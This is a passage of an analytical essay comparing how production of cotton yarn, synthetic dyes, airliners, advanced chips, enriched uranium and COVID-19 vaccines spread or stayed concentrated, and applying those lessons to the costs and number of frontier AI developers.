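A Chinese worker earned about a ninth of the English wage but tended less than a quarter as many machines, so almost half the cost advantage disappeared. The additional workers did not raise each machine's output. A loom produced about 6.1 yards of cloth an hour in England, 6.0 in Japan and 4.0 in China. In one Indian mill, a visitor watched two spinning frames for three minutes without seeing a thread break, and wrote that the spinners had hardly anything to do.

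Clark concluded that local culture determined how hard people worked, after rejecting the usual explanations. The machinery was nearly identical. Poor cotton breaks more often, but mills were just as overstaffed in jobs where breakage did not matter, such as removing full spools. Inexperience also explains little. The industry in the American South grew almost as fast as China's and hired hill farmers who had never seen a factory, yet its workers tended more than five times as many machines.

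This is the weakest part of his argument, because he reached it by elimination, and "culture" can stand for anything he did not measure. It also fits poorly with later events, since by the mid-1930s Japan exported more cotton cloth than Britain. Braguinsky and Hounshell, who re-examined the early Japanese mills, think historians have exaggerated both how easily the best technology spread there and how far the Japanese simply imitated it. They give an important role to competition, which moved machines and other assets between firms. The technology itself may also be part of the explanation. British mills mostly used the mule, a spinning machine that required a lot of skill, and Wright (2010), in *National Leadership and Competing Technological Paradigms*, found that productivity differed more between countries with the mule than with the simpler ring frame. Whatever the cause, Clark's comparison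 shows convincingly that a country could have the best machines and British managers without matching British productivity.

As a result, Britain lost its dominance in cotton very slowly. In 1911, 140 years after its first mill, it still had 40 percent of the world's factory spindles and 81 percent of net exports of yarn and cloth. It was even more dominant in machinery. The British firms in Wright's records, which start in 1878, supplied nearly 90 percent of world trade in cotton-spinning machines. Dozens of countries had learned to make yarn by then, but most still bought their machines from Lancashire.

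### How Germany won and lost the dye trade

The lead in synthetic dyes shifted between countries twice. The early breakthroughs came in Britain and France in the 1850s, some with the help of German chemists who could not find work at home. The German states had been competing to attract the best scientists to publicly funded institutes, which trained more chemists than local employers needed. In the early 1860s, new German firms began copying the British and French dyes, which they could do freely because Germany had no coherent national patent law until 1877. Kelly and O'Rourke cite the view that this also helped the German industry because, without patent protection, only efficient firms survived.

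Germany's 1877 patent law protected the process for making a dye but not the dye itself, so a rival could still sell the same colour if it found another way to make it. German firms began setting up research laboratories and hiring graduates to run them. British law allowed a company to patent a dye without producing it in Britain. Between 1891 and 1895, foreigners took out 600 British patents for coal-tar dyes and made none of those dyes in Britain. By 1914, German firms and their foreign subsidiaries accounted for 90 percent of world dye production.

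During the First World War, the British navy stopped German shipping, which cut German dye makers off from their customers. American textile mills had bought most of their dyes from Germany, and they ran so short that a German cargo submarine brought a load to Baltimore in 1916. After the United States entered the war, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which the government used to seize German-owned patents. A new body, the Chemical Foundation, then licensed the patents to American firms without the owners' consent.

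Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, asked whether the licences made American chemists more inventive. They used a difference-in-differences design on nearly 130,000 chemical inventions, comparing the change in patenting in narrow fields where American firms received licences with the change in fields where they did not. They found that the licences increased patenting by 20 percent. For example, if both kinds of field started with 10 American patents a year and the number rose to 15 without licences, an effect of that size would mean a rise to 18 with them.

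The comparison controls for anything that affected all of American chemistry equally, such as a general tariff or growing demand. It would be misleading if firms had asked for licences mainly in fields that were about to grow quickly anyway. An effect of 20 percent is also much smaller than a takeover of the industry, and patents measure invention, not whether a company can produce a good dye at a reasonable price. The German patents left out much of what American firms needed to know, so in 1921 Du Pont recruited several chemists from the German firm Bayer, although the German authorities tried to stop them from leaving. A century earlier, French mill owners had recruited British mechanics for the same reason.

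Germany lost its near-monopoly over dyes, but other countries' gains in chemistry did not come at the expense of German research. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the same licences were associated with a 28 percent increase in German invention in the affected fields, and they think the true effect may be larger because the war had left these fields at a disadvantage. In 1933 IG Farben, the company into which the big German dye firms had merged, patented a synthetic rubber good enough to replace natural rubber.

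### Who gained from industrial revolutions

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies matter more to a country's rise than dominance of the newest industries. The conventional view is that a country becomes a leading power by monopolising innovation in a few fast-growing sectors, such as cotton in the 1790s or dyes in the 1890s. General-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, raise productivity in many industries, but only after decades of adaptation. In Ding's account, the country that gains most has a great many ordinary engineers who can adapt these technologies, even if other countries have the best scientists or the most advanced firms.

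Ding's strongest example comes from the same years as German dyes. Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, helped by broad training in mechanical engineering. He makes a similar case for the late twentieth century, when Japan pulled ahead in consumer electronics and several kinds of computer hardware but did not overtake the United States economically, because many more Americans had been trained to put computers to use.

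The main objection to Ding's theory is that it rests on only three industrial revolutions, each of which has other explanations. The United States also had a huge internal market and plenty of coal, iron and land, and it is hard to say how much it would have risen without them. The theory is also difficult to apply to AI because it is about how well countries use a technology once they can get it, and Ding studied technologies that countries could buy or copy and then keep. A country with excellent engineers gains less from a hosted model if the supplier can withdraw it.

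### Whether frontier training is similar

In both industries, knowledge spread when people moved, and machines or patents helped only those who already understood them fairly well. This probably holds for training frontier models too. WIPO reports that unwritten expertise still spreads poorly unless the people who have it move or somebody writes it down. Written knowledge now spreads quickly, and the average time before a patent was first cited from abroad fell from about 2.8 years in the early 1970s to less than two by 2020. AI developers keep many of their methods secret, so patents are an imperfect guide to them, but researchers change employers and move between countries. Followers can also copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Chinese companies already make strong models, so the know-how is no longer confined to American firms.

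The machines are a bigger obstacle. A competent workshop could copy a spinning jenny, and the French were building their own within a few years, but nobody can copy an advanced chip that way. A country that learns to train models but has to import its chips resembles Bombay in 1895, which spun its own yarn on machines from Lancashire.

Entry was also cheap in cotton, at least at first. Juhász cites an estimate that an early spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and as late as the 1840s the typical French spinning firm had no steam-powered machine. Costs rose later but stayed well below those of a frontier model. At Clark's price of $12.72 per spindle, a complete English mill with 50,000 spindles cost about $640,000 in 1910, or roughly 2,400 years of a mill worker's wages. A model that costs $1 billion to develop would take about 17,000 years of wages for somebody earning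 $60,000, or seven times as much. The gap is much wider per year of use. Mill machinery lasted about 25 years, so it cost around 100 years of wages for each year of use, while a model that stays near the frontier for one year costs about 170 times that. At these costs, new developers are unlikely to enter in the numbers that French spinning firms did, though the figures are rough and a country content with a weaker model would pay much less.

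French spinners had about nine years of protection in which to learn, using machines that already made yarn they could sell. An AI developer with the same protection would be learning while better models appeared abroad every few months, although such rapid change would also make some of the leaders' experience obsolete. Protection can also hurt customers. Northern French buyers paid two to three times the earlier London price for yarn during the blockade, and a hospital restricted to domestic models might have to use much worse software than foreign hospitals do.

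Juhász is cautious about applying her result today. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), she said that such policies only really work for countries behind the technological frontier, and the article adds that multinational companies can now move technology and people around the world much more easily. Most countries are behind the frontier in AI, so protection might suit them. But French spinners could keep building machines from British designs while Napoleon kept out British yarn, whereas a government that kept out foreign AI services would still need foreign chips to train its own models, and export controls may prevent it from buying them.

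## Cases where production stayed in a few places

Large airliners, advanced chips, enriched uranium and COVID-19 vaccines cost far more to start making than cotton yarn did, and few companies or governments have managed it. In that respect they are probably more like frontier AI than yarn is.

### Airliners

A new large airliner usually costs more than $10 billion to develop, and by most estimates Boeing's 787 cost more than $30 billion. A manufacturer has to spend most of that before it delivers a single plane, and its first planes then take far more labour than later ones. In 1936 T. P. Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of the number built. Economists call this *learning by doing*. For the nth plane, the rule is

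labour = A × n^(−0.32)

where A is the labour for the first plane. The exponent is −0.32 because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. A manufacturer on its 800th plane is three doublings ahead of one on its 100th, so it needs only about half as much labour per plane.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's records to examine the labour needed to build the L-1011, a wide-body airliner of which the company made 250 between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of labour, about a sixth as much as the first. Labour requirements then rose again and peaked in March 1980, more than two years after the end of a late-1977 strike that Benkard considered as a possible cause.

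His explanation is that Lockheed forgot part of what it had learned. Output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and when orders fell, Lockheed laid off workers it often could not rehire. Under the union contract, a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Lockheed also introduced a shorter version of the plane in 1978, and experience with the older versions only partly carried over to it.

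Forgetting makes it easier for a newcomer to catch up, provided it can sell enough planes. Suppose a manufacturer retains 70 percent of its experience from one year to the next. If it builds 20 planes a year, its experience levels off at the equivalent of about 67 planes, and a newcomer building at the same rate reaches more than 80 percent of that level in five years. But a rival that builds 60 a year levels off at the equivalent of 200 planes and, by Wright's rule, needs about 30 percent less labour per plane than the smaller manufacturer. So a newcomer has to sell a lot of planes early on, when they cost the most to build.

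Lockheed failed to do this. The L-1011 competed with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and rarely sold for enough to cover even the cost of building one more plane. Lockheed lost several billion dollars and gave up making airliners.

Airbus got through the same stage with public money. France and West Germany set it up in 1970, and Spain and Britain joined later. Their governments lent Airbus much of the cost of developing each model, to be repaid from sales, so taxpayers bore much of the risk that a plane would fail. Airbus delivered its first plane in 1974 and then went more than a year with almost no orders. It first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003.

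The European Union has defended these subsidies by arguing that military contracts indirectly subsidise American manufacturers. Benkard points out that this depends partly on how much experience carries over from military to civil production. His data cover only one airliner, so they cannot settle the question. But if experience carries over only partly between two versions of the same plane, it probably carries over even less from a bomber to an airliner. Military contracts could still have helped in other ways, for example by paying for research. The World Trade Organization eventually ruled against subsidies on both sides.

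Far more countries use passenger jets than make them. Airlines in almost every country fly planes from Boeing or Airbus, and leasing companies own about half of the world's fleet, so a new airline can start without paying the full price of a plane. Much of the benefit has gone to airlines and their passengers, because two manufacturers selling nearly identical planes are each tempted to cut prices until neither can recover its development costs. McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997, which left two large manufacturers. The C919, made by China's state-owned COMAC, has been in airline service since 2023, but COMAC delivers few planes and buys the engines from an American-French joint venture.

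When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying Russian airlines, and foreign leasing companies demanded several hundred planes back. The airlines kept most of them and have since maintained them with parts from grounded planes or from dealers in third countries.

### Advanced chips and the machines that make them

A factory for the most advanced chips, called a fab, costs around $20 billion to build and equip. Spread over five years at 50,000 wafers a month, that adds about $6,700 to the cost of each wafer, the silicon disc that is cut into chips. If the fab runs half empty, it adds about $13,300. In the early 2000s about two dozen companies made leading-edge chips. Now three do: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. TSMC makes chips that other companies design, so it can fill its fabs with orders from firms that compete with one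 another.

A fab needs know-how as well as money to be productive. A new manufacturing process ruins many chips at first. Benkard writes that learning in industries like this comes mainly from engineers who study the output and keep making small changes to the process, whereas aircraft workers learn by repeating their tasks. Much of what the engineers learn is *tacit knowledge*, which people have but have not fully written down, and it is often specific to one set of machines. A competitor that buys identical equipment still has to work out most of this knowledge for itself.

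Production of the equipment is even more concentrated than production of the chips. To print the finest patterns on a wafer, chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation of machines. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and the resulting plasma gives off the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers it with very smooth mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, at around $200 million each and roughly twice that for the newest type.

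ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. In 2012 three of its customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to buy 23 percent of its shares between them and to pay about €1.4 billion towards its research. ASML buys parts from thousands of suppliers, and some of those parts are available from only one company. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and the lasers respectively, so a rival to ASML would also need other suppliers able to make them. Nikon and Canon, which had led the market for earlier lithography machines, never brought an EUV machine to market.

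People almost everywhere use advanced chips, if only in their phones, but the producers have kept more of the profit than aircraft makers did. ASML and TSMC each keep roughly half or more of their revenue after direct production costs. Both industries have few producers, so the difference probably comes from how close the substitutes are. An airline could bargain with Lockheed by threatening to buy from McDonnell Douglas, but a chipmaker that needs EUV machines has to buy them from ASML. If several AI companies offer nearly equal models, their customers may be in a position more like the airlines'.

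The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, and the United States has restricted sales of finished AI chips there. Chinese chipmakers responded by using older lithography machines and exposing each layer several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips. According to press reports in December 2025, a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers, though it had not yet made working chips. The engineers took their knowledge with them, as British spinning mechanics and German dye chemists had, but so far this has not produced a second supplier of EUV machines.

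### Skilled jobs stay longest

Airliners and chips are extreme cases, but skilled work in more ordinary technologies also tends to stay where it began. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) tracked 1,286 technologies across the United States. They identified the technologies from phrases, such as "cloud computing" and "smart phone", that appeared in several patents but had not existed before 1970, and that Wikipedia used mainly on pages about technologies. They found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned one of these technologies. To find out which technologies mattered most to business, they counted how often executives and investors mentioned each one in earnings calls.

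For each technology, they called the urban areas that produced most of the early patents its pioneer locations. Among the technologies with more than 100 mentions in earnings calls, 56 percent of the pioneer locations were in Silicon Valley or in the cities between Boston and Washington. They then compared places using

normalised share = (area's share of the technology's job postings) / (area's share of all job postings)

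A city with 2 percent of all job postings and 4 percent of those for cloud computing has a normalised share of 2. In the year an important technology emerged, the normalised share was about 1.08 higher in pioneer locations than elsewhere, after adjustment for general differences between places and years. This advantage then shrank by about 0.03 a year, and at that rate it would disappear after 34 years.

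Across all the technologies, the pioneers' advantage lasts about 45 years for high-skill jobs (occupations where more than 60 percent of workers have a degree) and about 31 years for low-skill jobs (where fewer than 30 percent do). The text of the advertisements suggests that this is because jobs using a technology, such as selling cinema tickets with a tablet, spread widely, while jobs in research, development and production stay near the pioneers. The share of postings that require a degree also falls, from 57 percent in a technology's first year to about 50 percent thirty years later.

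The durations are much less certain than the difference between the two kinds of job. Kalyani and colleagues observed ten years of job postings and extrapolated a linear trend well beyond that period. Their estimates of how long a technology's jobs take to spread evenly across the country range from 54 to 82 years, depending on the method. They also measured advertisements, which may not lead to hires.

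The study covers a single country, where engineers can move without a visa and companies can ship equipment to another state without an export licence. Skilled work might spread more slowly between countries, though distance itself may matter little. *The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software* (2026) traces how new programming skills reach other cities, and finds that a skill from Silicon Valley quickly reaches Bengaluru, almost 14,000 kilometres away, if developers there already work with related skills. This favours places that already have a software industry.

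### Uranium enrichment and the closed order books

A long-lasting lead in production gives the supplier power over its customers, at least until they find another source. Governments tested this in the 1970s with nuclear fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and most power reactors need 3 or 4 percent. Raising the proportion is called enrichment, and producers measure the work it takes in separative work units (SWU). The United States' three enrichment plants, built for its weapons programme in the 1940s and 1950s, supplied nearly all commercial reactors outside the communist countries for many years.

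The American government saw this as a way to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that could rely on American fuel had less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also produce material for bombs. They also had to accept American conditions on how they used the fuel. But the policy depended on the United States having fuel to sell.

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the US uranium enrichment plants, made its contracts much stricter. Customers now had to sign eight years before the first delivery, commit to fixed quantities for ten years and pay part of the price in advance. The Arab oil embargo that autumn sent utilities rushing to order reactors. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 1975 that by the end of June 1974 the AEC had signed or pending contracts to fuel 364,000 megawatts of reactors. Its plants could fuel about 290,000 megawatts,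 or 320,000 if it stretched their output.

The AEC had to decide which customers would not get firm contracts. A strict first-come, first-served rule would have given Japanese customers 25 of the 27 contracts they had requested and Western European customers one of 33. The AEC moved six of Japan's contracts elsewhere, five of them to France, Germany and Spain. For the remaining 45 foreign requests, it offered only conditional contracts, which depended on regulators approving the reuse of plutonium as reactor fuel, though President Nixon promised that the United States would supply the fuel in any case. The AEC then stopped taking orders for almost four years.

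The U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, written in late 1974, warned that this "contracting gap" was encouraging foreign customers to look for other suppliers or start their own programmes. It said the gap was hard to close because the Ford administration wanted private companies to build the next plant, which would cost nearly $3 billion (around $20 billion in today's money), and no company had committed to doing so.

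The closure probably did more to bring customers to existing European projects than to get those projects started. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had formed Urenco in 1971, and France and its partners had set up Eurodif in 1973. As late as March 1974, the AEC's Brussels office reported that European utilities had little interest in American contracts, partly because they expected to buy from these two. GAO's *Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy* (1980) attributes the American loss of customers to several causes, including the stricter contracts, slow export licences and other countries' wish to be independent.

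In 1979 the United States still had contracts for about 71 percent of the enriched uranium that other countries needed, but the Department of Energy expected the American share to fall to 43 percent by 1990. GAO concluded that using enrichment to influence other countries had become "an outdated and unrealistic idea". Nuclear power grew more slowly than planned, and American plants were running at about 40 percent of capacity by 1980. Independence from American supply was expensive for some members of Eurodif, the French-led enrichment consortium, because they had committed to buying more fuel than they needed.

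New technology also made entry easier. The $3 billion plant would have used gaseous diffusion, which is practical only on a very large scale, and would have produced 9 million SWU a year. Urenco used centrifuges, which it could add gradually, and in 1980 it was serving customers with about half a million SWU a year.

Even so, production did not spread far, partly because governments have discouraged new enrichment plants for fear of nuclear weapons. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, four producers had almost all of the world's capacity in 2022: Russia's Rosatom with 44 percent, Urenco with 29, China's CNNC with 14 and France's Orano with 12. The United States now depends on a European company, Urenco, which runs the country's only commercial enrichment plant. Power Magazine's *America’s Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* reports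 that Urenco will expand it by nearly 50 percent. Orano plans another American plant in Oak Ridge, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026). One of the three original American plants was also in Oak Ridge.

Customers had time to look elsewhere because they needed new contracts years before they needed fuel, and their existing contracts continued. Anyone who relies on a hosted AI model would have much less time. The American experience suggests that a country has to be dependable to remain one of the few producers, because each doubt about supply gives its customers a reason to pay for an alternative.

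### COVID-19 vaccines

Buyers of COVID-19 vaccines could not wait for an alternative. Companies had working vaccines within a year, but making enough for everybody took much longer. *The WTO and Vaccine Supply Chain Resilience during a Pandemic* (Bown, 2023) explains why companies would have built too little capacity on their own. A vaccine factory is worthless if the vaccine fails its trials, so a company would rather wait for the results before building one. It also could not earn much by producing faster. Vaccines sold for between $4 and $60 per course, so even the most expensive sold for only about 1 percent of the estimated value to society of about $6,200.

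The US government therefore paid companies to build before the results were in. It signed contracts worth more than $1 billion each for five vaccine candidates and agreed to buy a sixth from Pfizer. Three of the six did not get American authorisation in time to matter. In return for its money, the government required the companies to deliver at least 100 million doses to the United States before supplying anyone else, and American factories could not export those first doses. In response, the companies set up parallel supply chains in other countries, which spread production but may have slowed learning at each factory.

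Other rich countries also bought early. *COVID-19 vaccine inequity in African low-income countries* reports that by mid-August 2020, before any of these vaccines had finished its trials, the United States had secured 800 million doses and Britain 340 million. Low-income countries began buying through the African Union in January 2021. They also hoped to get doses from COVAX, an international programme to buy and share vaccines. But COVAX's main early supplier was an Indian manufacturer, and India largely stopped vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 during a severe COVID-19 wave.

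The table's first row comes from *Pharmaceutical Industry’s Engagement in the Global Equitable Distribution of COVID-19 Vaccines*, and the second comes from *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023). The other rows come from *A Global Study on the Correlates of Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* and the Irish Examiner's *Covid vaccine figures lay bare global inequality as global target missed*. About 8 percent of the world's people live in low-income countries.

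| Date | Measure | Richer countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | Share of all doses | over 87% | 0.2% |
| 1 October 2021 | Doses per 100 people | over 100 | 3.6 |
| 25 December 2021 | People with at least one dose | 57.4% (whole world) | 8.3% |
| Mid-2022 | People fully vaccinated | nearly 75% | about 14% |

Lower-middle-income countries were in between, with just over 40 doses per 100 people in October 2021. COVAX delivered 957 million doses by the end of that year, less than half of what it had promised. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* attributes the shortfall mainly to rich countries' separate deals with manufacturers, though India's halt on exports must also have contributed.

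The vaccines reached poor countries fairly quickly, but in tiny amounts. Gozzi and colleagues studied twenty low- and lower-middle-income countries, which started vaccinating only one to four months after the United States. Using an epidemic model, they estimate that starting when the United States did, without any more doses, would have prevented 6 to 50 percent of COVID-19 deaths up to October 2021, depending on the country. Vaccinating at the American rate would have prevented 54 to 94 percent. The second estimate assumes that a country such as Uganda could have given injections as fast as the United States if it had had the doses, which is doubtful. By October 2022 vaccines were no longer scarce, yet only about one in ten low-income countries had vaccinated 40 percent of their people.

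Trade data later showed that the United States had not banned exports of the materials needed to make vaccines, although manufacturers in India and Germany and President Macron of France had accused it of doing so in 2021. The materials were short because too many factories wanted them at once, and American manufacturers had first claim on those they needed for government orders. For a company abroad that could not get filters or bioreactor bags, the effect may have been much the same as a ban.

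### Comparing the cases

The costs in the next table are only roughly comparable, because some are for developing a product and others for building a factory.

| Case | Approximate cost of entry | Number of producers | Does the buyer keep the good? | When supply stopped or ran short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large airliners | $10 billion or more per model | 2, plus COMAC on a small scale | Yes, unless leased, but it needs parts | Russian airlines kept flying the planes they had |
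| Leading-edge chips | $20 billion per fab | 3 | Yes | Existing devices kept working; buyers waited or used older chips |
| EUV machines | Over €6 billion in research | 1 | Yes, but it needs ASML's service | Chinese firms made chips on older machines, at higher cost |
| Uranium enrichment | $3 billion in 1974 for a diffusion plant; less for a small centrifuge plant | 4 | Yes, until the reactor uses it up | Old contracts continued; new orders went to Europe and the Soviet Union |
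| COVID-19 vaccines | Over $1 billion per candidate | 8 developers with World Health Organization emergency approval by the end of 2021 | The dose is used at once; protection fades | Poor countries waited months for small deliveries |

Vaccines had the most producers in the table and the worst shortage, so the number of producers is a poor predictor of how much a stoppage will hurt. What the buyer already has matters more. An airline has its planes and a reactor has its current load of fuel, but a country without vaccines had nothing to fall back on. A hospital that uses a hosted AI model also has no copy of its own, though it may be able to switch to another company's model much faster than a country could find another vaccine.

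These cases cannot show that a high cost of entry keeps production in a few places, because this section includes only cases where production stayed concentrated. Other industries with expensive factories spread to new countries. South Korea had almost no steel industry in the 1960s and no advanced chip industry in the 1970s, yet it became a leading producer of steel and memory chips. Including those industries would make concentration look much less permanent.

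The conclusion also depends on the date of the comparison. European producers were selling large airliners and enriched uranium by 1980, but in 1970 both would have looked like American products and likely to remain so. In each case governments also changed the outcome, by subsidising Airbus, discouraging new enrichment plants or blocking exports of EUV machines, so the table cannot separate the effect of cost from the effect of policy.

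The interruptions in supply are not a fair sample either. People remember the closed order books of 1974 and the vaccine shortage of 2021 because they caused trouble, while thousands of supply contracts that ran without a problem left no history to study. The cases show what can happen to customers when supply stops, but not how often it stops. Estimating that, and the effect of entry costs, would require listing industries by their cost of entry at some past date, including forgotten ones, and counting the producers and interruptions over the following decades.

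## How many producers of frontier AI can there be, and where

At its current rate, Anthropic spends more on computing in a year than Boeing spent on developing the 787. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's computing bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Part of that money pays for answering customers' requests. A newcomer has no customers yet, so entering the field costs less than the total.

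### What a frontier model costs

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes a fairly small part of the budget. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending rose about ninetyfold in roughly the same period. Companies rarely disclose what their newest runs cost, so some may have cost more, but most of the growth in spending has probably gone to things other than final training runs.

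Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run from the number of operations it takes:

cost = operations / (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. The hospital's model with 100 billion parameters took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. On chips that peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 25 percent utilisation and a price of $2 per chip per hour, that training would cost about $13 million.

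Denain and Wu then compared the cost of final runs with the total that three companies spent on compute for research and development (R&D). Two of the three, MiniMax and Z.ai, are smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
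| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, and models the companies never released. A follower that already knows which ideas work could skip many experiments, so it should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a single video model, whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent, similar to the other two.

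Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that R&D staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model, hardware for 47 to 67 percent, and energy for only 2 to 6 percent. Inference is an additional cost. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training. Its revenue was about $4.5 billion, so investors had to cover the rest. A newcomer would need billions of dollars a year before it had any customers to compete with a company like Anthropic, but only a few hundred million to compete with Z.ai.

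A developer can rent its chips, as MiniMax does, but somebody has to build the data centres. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, and more than $1 trillion in 2027. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend $670 billion in 2026, or about 2 percent of American GDP.

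For a long time, the cloud companies could pay for this with cash from their businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Investors have so far been willing to provide the money. In August, Epoch AI concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

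### How many companies can cover the cost

A standard economic model, Cournot competition, shows how a fixed cost limits the number of producers. Suppose n companies sell equally good answers. Each company chooses how many to sell, and the price falls as the total quantity Q rises, so that price = a − bQ. If an answer costs c to produce, each company ends up earning

S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b

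before it pays its fixed cost F. S represents the size of the market and equals four times what a monopolist would earn. The model suits AI reasonably well because companies have to commit to chips and data centres long before they sell the answers.

If S is 100, a single company earns 25, two earn 11.1 each, three earn 6.25, four earn 4 and five earn 2.8. Companies keep entering until the next one would earn less than its fixed cost. If F is 4, the market supports four companies, which just break even, and if F is 11, it supports two.

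The number of companies depends only on the ratio of S to F. It has to be at least 9 for two companies, 25 for four and 100 for nine. If the market and the fixed cost both grow tenfold, the number of companies stays the same.

In AI, the spending needed to compete probably does grow with the market, because a bigger market makes it worth spending more on a better model, and rivals then have to match that spending or sell something worse. Economists call this an endogenous sunk cost. In cotton, a bigger market for yarn mostly meant more mills, since mill owners did not have to buy much better spindles every few months. Anthropic and OpenAI had annual revenues in the tens of billions of dollars by May 2026, but Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. A booming AI market therefore does not necessarily make room for many more companies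 at the frontier.

The number of producers also depends on how hard they compete. If their models are identical and they compete only on price, they cut prices until none can recover its fixed cost, as with near-identical airliners, and only one can survive. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found that the market was close to this. Many observers thought that the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. The models were also close substitutes, since in user comparisons the top-ranked model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating the second.

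Yet the number of competitors had risen. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra first circulated the paper, GPT-4 had a clear lead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

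They still expect economies of scale to push the market towards concentration, and they worry that AI companies will combine with their suppliers or with companies that sell products using AI. The entry of 16 developers does not refute that expectation, because they all entered while investors were willing to fund them in the hope of later profits. About 20 companies once made CT scanners with similar hopes. The test will come when investors want their money back, or when a frontier model costs more than most investors will risk.

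Current estimates of concentration depend on what one counts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Shares of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, give a score of about 1,150, equivalent to roughly nine equal companies. Developers' shares of the frontier models released in 2025 give about 490, equivalent to about 20 equal companies.

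Both numbers probably make the market look more open than it is. OpenRouter users have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch, unlike most ChatGPT users. The count of releases includes 164 models in one year, far more than could have been among the most capable in the world. Chinese organisations released 79 of them, American ones 68, and the rest of the world 17. Three American companies are at the very top, or five if one counts everyone with enough compute to try to join them.

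The Chinese developers have much lower fixed costs, but the six leading Chinese AI companies also take in only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The entry model could be applied separately to this cheaper part of the market, where a company spends a few hundred million dollars on a somewhat weaker AI model. This part of the market may support many more producers, as long as not all customers insist on the best model.

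### Who has the compute

Countries' shares of compute are far more unequal than their shares of released models. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. They found no major AI cluster in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

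AI compute in the United States is spread across several companies. Researchers often measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million. It also estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which now develops xAI's models) probably account for less than half of the world's AI compute. Estimates for individual companies are rough. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google does not say how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

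A newcomer with enough money could try to outbid other users for existing chips. Even established developers rent from each other. SpaceXAI owns the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic as one of the data centre's users. Renting lowers the cost of entry, but a developer that rents from a competitor could lose access to the chips when the competitor wants them back.

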